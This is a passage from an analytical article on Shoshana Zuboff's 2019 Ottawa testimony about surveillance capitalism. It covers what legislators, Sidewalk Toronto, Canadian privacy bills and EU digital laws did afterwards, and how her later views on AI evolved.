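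McNamee defended his call for temporary shutdowns by arguing that the companies would not accept the other witnesses' reforms unless governments had shown they were willing to switch the platforms off. He conceded to Edwin Tong of Singapore that he would not normally favour so much intervention, but said he saw no alternative.

Tong drew a different lesson from Sri Lanka's shutdown, arguing that governments need powers to "intervene swiftly" against online falsehoods. Three weeks earlier, Singapore's parliament had passed a law letting ministers order corrections and removals. Tong's argument shifted the discussion from a business model to state control of speech. McNamee agreed that speed mattered but preferred to keep companies from getting the data in the first place.

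Zimmermann told Zuboff that his voters feared governments would shut the platforms down, and asked how legislators could act without appearing to be censors. She replied that authoritarian governments "would love Roger's recommendation", and that this was obviously not the intention in Ottawa. She said that in every city on her recent travels she had asked audiences to shout out one word for what had brought them there, and had heard the same words, such as "anxiety", "manipulation" and "control". She advised legislators to build on local movements such as Barcelona's and to educate the public.

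People who come to hear Zuboff speak about surveillance capitalism are not a representative sample of voters. The Harvard Gazette later reported that the concern she met on a 14-month speaking tour had made her optimistic for the first time since 2007, but those audiences had also chosen to hear her. Her first remedy answered Zimmermann better. A rule against collecting location data applies regardless of what anyone posts, so a government cannot easily use it to silence a critic. She weakened this answer when she told the Mexican senator Antares Guadalupe Vázquez Alatorre that there had to be "routine ways for lies to be stopped", without saying who would decide what was a lie.

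The historian Heidi Tworek had used the example of Weimar radio to show how a hostile government can inherit well-meant controls. As a safeguard, she proposed social media councils, an idea she had put forward with two colleagues, in which civil society groups, companies and others would meet regularly to deal with such problems. Maria Ressa, the journalist from Manila, preferred to start by "pulling one thread", because she worried that turning everything upside down would destroy what was useful. She said only the platforms could act quickly enough in the short term. Her team at Rappler had found 26 fake accounts that could reach up to three million others, and she wanted Facebook to remove such networks as well as check individual posts. Zuboff's programme offered Ressa little immediate help because it would take years to produce benefits.

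### Can legislators keep up?

Michel Picard, the Canadian member who had brought a heavily annotated copy of Zuboff's book, quoted former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as saying that technology changes too fast for governments to regulate. Zuboff called this ideology. She said Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek had defended free markets because nobody can know everything that happens in them. She argued that the new companies do have this knowledge, and so know "too much to qualify for freedom".

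This argument has two weaknesses. A company that can estimate a 5 percent chance of a click knows far more than a shopkeeper, but its knowledge is still far from complete. And even a company with total knowledge might change its products faster than parliament can amend a statute. A rule about a practice, such as keeping location data, would probably last longer than a rule about a particular product, which is a practical reason to prefer her approach, though she did not give it.

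Peter Kent, a Conservative member, asked whether companies would leave countries that regulated them. Google had already said it would stop taking political advertisements in Canada because of a new elections law. Balsillie called that "the best news possible", since the revenue was trivial to Google and he wanted to ban personalised political advertising anyway. A government would find it much harder to welcome a company's threat to withdraw its search engine or social network.

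### Ethics and the Ervin inquiry

Records from 1974 do not support Zuboff's statement to Ouzzine that Senator Ervin's inquiry ended all federal funding for behaviour modification. The inquiry's staff report found the federal government still "involved heavily" in such programmes, according to the abstract in NCJRS (1974), the US Justice Department's research library. Several agencies were funding or approving the research without effective review or guidelines.

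In February 1974, months before the report came out, the Justice Department's Law Enforcement Assistance Administration barred the use of its crime-fighting grants for behaviour modification, as *U.S. Bars Crime Fund Use On Behavioral Modification* (Oelsner, 1974) reported. The inquiry was already under way and may well have contributed to the decision. Oelsner's next article on the subject, six days later, was headlined *Behavior Control Issue Unresolved*.

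Federal prisons also kept using the practice. At a hearing that month, printed as the House Judiciary Committee's *Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons* (1974), the bureau's director, Norman Carlson, said he was closing START, a programme in Missouri that gave violent inmates more privileges as their conduct improved. He said too few men qualified, with only 19 having taken part in 16 months. But he defended the use of rewards in general, and said that methods from an earlier scheme, which paid young offenders for schoolwork, had spread to education programmes in other federal institutions.

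In the years that followed, reformers mostly tried to regulate these programmes. Friedman's *Legal Regulation of Applied Behavior Analysis in Mental Institutions and Prisons* (1975) cited the Ervin report and proposed standards for consent and review, on the premise that some people would genuinely want such treatment. Three years later the federal health department (DHEW, 1978) announced rules for psychosurgery (brain surgery meant to change behaviour or mood) in programmes it supported. It planned to ban the operation only for prisoners, children and patients who could not give informed consent.

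The true history still answers Ouzzine's doubt that anyone can legislate on ethics, because rules on consent do so. It is a weaker precedent for abolition, because Ervin's colleagues could also threaten to withdraw public money from prisons and hospitals. No legislature has that leverage over a company funded by advertising.

### Small countries and a ten-year horizon

Andy Daniel, the speaker of St Lucia's House of Assembly, asked how small countries could protect themselves. He said that when the first world sneezes, his region catches a cold. Balsillie advised the legislators to turn their meetings into a permanent institution. On the Monday, he had suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up after the 2008 financial crisis.

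Zuboff took up the idea and proposed that countries test policies for one another. The group would choose some interventions, different members would act as a "living laboratory" for each, and all would watch the results and copy what worked. For example, one country could ban the use of location data in advertising while another taxed microtargeting. The plan would spread the risk of mistakes, but a company might find it cheaper to leave a country as small as St Lucia, which has fewer than 200,000 people, than to adapt. McNamee told Daniel that small countries had very little room to act alone, and that Google and Facebook were clever at playing governments off against each other. The experiments would therefore need to include at least one market too large for the companies to abandon.

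Kent had doubted that democracies would agree on common rules any time soon. Zuboff accepted that such a change was "not the work of a day or a month or a year". She thought it might take five years and could certainly happen within ten, by 2029.

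## What did legislators do afterwards?

The legislators questioned Facebook, Google and Twitter for nearly three hours after Zuboff's panel left, and Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla the next morning. According to the Ethics Committee's June 2019 report, the companies accepted that privacy rules should be stronger and said they would work with governments against election interference. They also agreed that they should take responsibility for removing harmful content and be more accountable for their algorithms.

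The companies gave up little by making these concessions. Zuckerberg had already asked for new rules on privacy and elections in March, and a company can accept every item on the list and still sell advertising based on its predictions. The report does not describe anyone questioning the companies about Zuboff's charge against their business model. The only exchange it reprints is between Zimmer and Neil Potts of Facebook, about the empty chairs.

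Damian Collins pressed Potts about a doctored video that made Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, sound drunk. Potts said Facebook had limited its spread and told users it was false, but had not removed it. They were arguing about content moderation, though Zuboff had told the same legislators that morning that content moderation did not exist.

On 29 May, according to the Ethics Committee's transcript, Mark Ryland of Amazon asked lawmakers not to constrain "important efficiencies like economies of scale and scope". That Monday, Zuboff had named the same two economies as the reasons companies collect so much data. Ryland also said that Amazon did not use its customers' data without their consent, but he was speaking about businesses that rent its computers, so his statement did not cover what Amazon infers from its shoppers. Microsoft's John Weigelt said customers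 own their data, but Zuboff thought that kind of right would miss the shadow text.

Alan Davidson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, came closest to agreeing with her. He said visitors to leading American news sites encountered dozens of trackers from other companies, sometimes 30 or 40. He suggested that anyone who sees misinformation online should ask what data had made them a target for it. Davidson said the industry's long-standing practice of telling people what it collected and letting them opt out was not working. He wanted clear limits on what companies may collect and use, consent that people can give for one use and later withdraw, and a regulator with real power. He was asking for less than Zuboff, since a company could still build profiles of people who agreed. Mozilla also had a tie to the business she attacked, since most of its income came from Google, which paid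 to be the default search engine in Firefox.

When Zimmer closed the hearings, he had taken up the term surveillance capitalism himself.

### The Ottawa Declaration and the June report

On 28 May, parliamentarians from the eleven countries signed the Ottawa Declaration, which the Ethics Committee printed with its report. They declared an "unwavering commitment" to fostering competition, making social media platforms more accountable, protecting personal data and strengthening democracy, and said they were willing to keep meeting. The declaration bans nothing and sets no deadline. Its strongest statement on privacy is that regulation "may be necessary".

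The declaration's firmest language concerns speech. Its signatories thought governments should impose measures on platforms to prevent activities that "threaten social peace", a position closer to Edwin Tong's than to Zuboff's.

The June report, which has nine pages of text, quotes Zuboff first among the witnesses and at length, from her definition of surveillance capitalism to her conclusion that it is "an assault on democracy". It includes none of her three remedies and makes no new recommendations for legislation. It refers readers instead to those the Ethics Committee had made in December 2018 in *Democracy under threat*, which included stronger privacy law, more powers for the privacy commissioner and more transparency about algorithms. The committee had therefore settled on its legislative programme five months before Zuboff spoke, so it is hard to credit her with later bills that proposed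 similar measures.

The Grand Committee met again in Dublin on 7 November 2019, where its members called for a moratorium on microtargeted political advertisements containing false or misleading information until governments had regulated them properly. This was more specific than anything in the Ottawa Declaration, though still only a request. During the pandemic, members met online as the International Grand Committee on Disinformation, but the group did not become the permanent institution that Jim Balsillie had wanted.

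### Sidewalk Toronto

A development project in Toronto provided a local test of Zuboff's argument. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, an agency of the federal, provincial and city governments, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a district on 12 acres of disused lakeside land called Quayside. Sidewalk Labs, which was owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, committed US$50 million to the planning. It proposed timber towers, heated pavements, underground tunnels for deliveries and rubbish, and sensors to measure how people used the streets.

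Zuboff called the city the front line because she thought computation would begin to replace local government there. Her account of economies of scope suggests another reason, which is that people have less control over data collection on the street than online. The woman who searched for running shoes can close her browser, but if a sensor on a lamp post records her run, she can avoid it only by running somewhere else. Nobody can ask every passer-by for consent, either.

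Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario and one of the project's best-known advisers, had already resigned over that problem. She had joined Sidewalk Labs on the understanding that sensors would remove anything identifying a person at the moment of collection, and she left in October 2018 after learning that the company would not require this of other firms working in the district. The same month, Balsillie called the project "a colonizing experiment in surveillance capitalism", so Zuboff's term was part of the Toronto debate well before she came to Ottawa. In April 2019 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association went to court to stop the project.

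Sidewalk Labs published its full plan on 24 June 2019, four weeks after Zuboff's testimony. It ran to more than 1,500 pages and proposed extending some of the company's ideas across about 190 acres. Under the plan, an independent "Urban Data Trust" would decide who could collect data in public places and on what terms. The company promised not to sell personal information, not to use it for advertising, and not to share it with other Alphabet companies without people's explicit consent.

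This answered Zuboff directly. If the company kept those promises, Quayside would have no human futures market, and it would be hard to call the district surveillance capitalism by her own definition. But the company stood to gain by changing the promises later. Google had once promised to keep the browsing records of DoubleClick, its advertising network, separate from information that identified people, and it dropped that promise in 2016.

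Waterfront Toronto's chair, Stephen Diamond, objected to the plan at once, mainly because it covered much more land than the agency had offered. On 31 October 2019 the two sides agreed to go back to the original 12 acres. Sidewalk Labs gave up the data trust and accepted that existing privacy law and public bodies would govern any data.

The company abandoned the project on 7 May 2020. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" worldwide and in Toronto's property market, which he said had made the 12-acre project too difficult to finance without giving up core parts of the plan. Balsillie and other opponents called the decision a victory for the citizens who had fought the project. In their view, public resistance had taken away the land and the control that made it worthwhile to Alphabet.

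The two explanations are compatible. The pandemic had made the property market uncertain, and the company would have had more ways to recover its costs on 190 acres than on 12. Outsiders cannot tell whether the smaller project would have survived in a normal year, because they do not have Alphabet's internal calculations. But local opponents and a public landowner had won their main concessions in October, before the pandemic. No legislature had passed a new privacy law to help them. They succeeded largely because the landowner could refuse the company a site, a power few communities have over a search engine. Waterfront Toronto chose conventional developers for the site in 2022.

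### Canada's failed privacy bills

Canada's main privacy law for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, dates from 2000. Under it, Daniel Therrien, the privacy commissioner, could not enforce his findings against Facebook. He took the company to court in 2020. His office lost in 2023 but won at the Federal Court of Appeal in September 2024, more than five years after the original findings.

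The government first tried to replace the law with Bill C-11, introduced in November 2020. It would have let the commissioner issue binding orders and exposed companies to fines of up to 5 percent of their worldwide revenue for the worst offences. But Therrien called it "a step back overall", because he thought it gave commercial interests too much weight relative to privacy. The bill died when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called an election in August 2021.

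Bill C-27 followed in June 2022 with similar penalties and a separate act on artificial intelligence. One clause came close to Zuboff's concern with economies of action, though the drafters did not necessarily take the idea from her. It let companies use personal data without consent for certain business activities and "legitimate interests", but not to influence a person's behaviour or decisions. The search company could have kept the woman's records without her consent to protect its service against fraud, but could have used them to time an advertisement for the end of her run only with her consent. The bill died in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued.

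Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence in May 2025, promised a new privacy bill but said he would not simply bring back C-27. Until a replacement takes effect, the federal act of 2000 still applies to companies. The government moved away from one of the proposals Zuboff had endorsed in Ottawa, strict data rules for political parties. Bill C-4, a cost-of-living bill it introduced in June 2025, also contained provisions to shield federal parties from provincial privacy laws.

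Quebec has done more. Since September 2023, businesses there that use technology that can identify, locate or profile people have had to first tell them so and explain how to turn those functions on. The province's privacy regulator interprets this to mean that the functions must be off by default, and the gift-card experiment suggests that such defaults matter.

### What European law forbids

The European Union has gone further than Canada. Its leadership has a documented connection to Zuboff through her book rather than her testimony. In November 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, travelled to Berlin to present Zuboff with the Axel Springer Award for *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Zuboff (2026), in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, recalls von der Leyen promising that in Europe the individual would remain "a citizen – with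 rights and control over our own lives". The ceremony shows that von der Leyen knew of Zuboff's ideas, but not that they shaped the laws her Commission later proposed.

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, bans online platforms from showing anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions. It also bans them from showing children any advertisements based on profiling. Both bans apply to social networks and marketplaces, but generally not to search engines. Neither ban stops platforms from showing adults advertisements based on profiling that uses other data, such as an interest in running shoes. The Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their feeds that does not depend on profiling.

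The Digital Markets Act instead regulates how the largest companies combine data. Since March 2024, companies such as Google and Meta have needed users' consent to merge personal data from their services, or to use data from other companies' websites and apps for advertising. Germany's competition authority had made a similar demand of Facebook in 2019, in the decision Jason Kint praised in Ottawa. The EU's Court of Justice backed the authority's approach in July 2023 and found that Facebook's business interests alone did not justify personalised advertising without consent.

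Meta responded by offering Europeans a choice between paying a monthly fee and agreeing to tracking. The Commission ruled in April 2025 that this was not a real choice and fined the company €200 million. Meta then agreed to add a third option from January 2026, a free version that uses less personal data and shows less personalised advertisements. The dispute shows why it matters whether consent makes these practices acceptable, a question Zuboff left open in Ottawa. European law mostly treats consent as sufficient, so regulators and companies spend years arguing over what counts as consent.

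The EU has come close to what Balsillie asked for on political advertising. Since October 2025, anyone targeting political advertisements online has been allowed to use personal data only if it was collected from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent. Even with consent, they may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. Balsillie had welcomed Google's similar decision in Canada, but the EU withdrawal also removed a cheap way for small parties and campaign groups to reach voters.

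Measured against the four operations that Zuboff wanted to interrupt or outlaw, the results are uneven:

- Taking experience without asking is often illegal in the EU, where companies need a lawful reason to collect personal data, but consent obtained through a pop-up window can provide one.
- People have gained more knowledge of what companies do. Platforms must explain the main reasons a person sees an advertisement, and Europe's highest court has strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions. They still do not routinely see what a company infers about them.
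- Making predictions from personal data remains lawful for most purposes.
- So does the trade in human futures, apart from the bans for children and sensitive data.

Democrats in the US Congress proposed a broader ban in January 2022. Their bill, the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, would have forbidden most targeting based on personal data while still allowing a shoe shop to advertise beside a search for shoes. It never came to a vote. Maryland restricts data collection more than most states do. Its privacy law, in effect since October 2025, lets companies collect only the data reasonably necessary for a product or service that the customer has requested, and forbids them to sell sensitive data. The limit on collection comes close to a ban on collecting behavioural surplus, though adults who do not want targeted advertisements still have to opt out.

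The European Commission has since begun to loosen its rules. In 2025 it withdrew a long-stalled proposal for stricter privacy in electronic communications, and that November it proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about a person would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying them. Advertising companies that know people only by a code could try to use this to avoid having to follow much of the law. Another amendment would make it easier to train AI systems on personal data without consent, and a third would let companies refuse some of people's requests to see their data.

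The Commission argues that simpler rules would help European companies compete. The EU's data protection authorities supported some of the changes but urged legislators in February 2026 to reject the new definition. Other parts of the package would restrict companies. Websites would have to let people refuse tracking with one click and could not ask again for six months. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree before any of it becomes law.

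### From outlawing "in many cases" to abolition

Zuboff's demands became simpler and more sweeping as these laws took shape. In Ottawa she had asked legislators to outlaw the basic operations "in many cases". By November 2019 she was calling for a ban on markets in predictions. In *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary, she compared these markets with those in human organs and slaves, which governments forbid because of the harm they inevitably cause.

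A ban on a market is easier to explain than a list of operations, but it might be easier to evade. The search company in the running-shoe example charges for clicks and doesn't share its forecasts, so it could argue that it sells no predictions.

In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, Zuboff (2022) argues for abolishing an earlier stage of the business, the secret collection of human data on a massive scale. Without that data, companies would have little to base their predictions on. She describes surveillance capitalism and democracy as rival institutional orders, one of which will eventually absorb the functions of the other, and concludes that it is "not possible to have both". The two have coexisted for more than twenty years. This does not refute her, because she expects the loser to decline gradually, but it is hard to say how long they would have to coexist to prove her wrong.

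Zuboff argued for abolition again in an essay in El País in July 2026. The summary above it compares the practices she wants to abolish with child labour and slavery, which societies ended because their human cost was unacceptable. Child labour is the more useful precedent because lawmakers banned it and kept the factories, much as Zuboff wants to keep digital technology. However, an inspector can usually establish a child's age, while a ban on secret data collection would first need a workable definition of secrecy.

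The essay also puts more weight on individuals than her testimony did. In Ottawa she had warned legislators against identifying the problem with particular leaders. According to the essay's summary, "a group of corporate power brokers" is responsible for the collapse of democracy around the world. Richter (2026) recounts one of her examples in *El cambio de paradigma del capitalismo*, a column in a Mexican newspaper. In a 1998 BBC interview, Eric Schmidt, who later ran Google, was asked whether he really wanted a jungle in which the most powerful survive and those below have no safety net. Schmidt agreed and said he was proud of it.

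Zuboff calls the resulting system "totalitarianism for profit". In the passages Richter quotes, she describes a future in which technology's leaders remake every part of society as a branch of information science that only they can govern, with no place for citizens. El País lists OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the essay's subjects, alongside Google and Facebook.

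She had set out her view of AI more directly in December 2025, in an interview with the same newspaper titled *Shoshana Zuboff, philosopher*. She said AI is "simply surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand", with new methods but "still based on theft". This differs from her Ottawa account, which described AI as a tool that companies used to make predictions about people.

The charge of theft has an obvious basis, since AI companies trained their models on vast amounts of writing and pictures without asking the people who made them. This resembles the first step in Zuboff's account, taking human experience as free raw material. The rest of her account fits less well, because a company that charges a monthly subscription for a chatbot is selling the use of a machine and doesn't need to sell predictions of what subscribers will do. That difference began to narrow in February 2026,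 when OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT.
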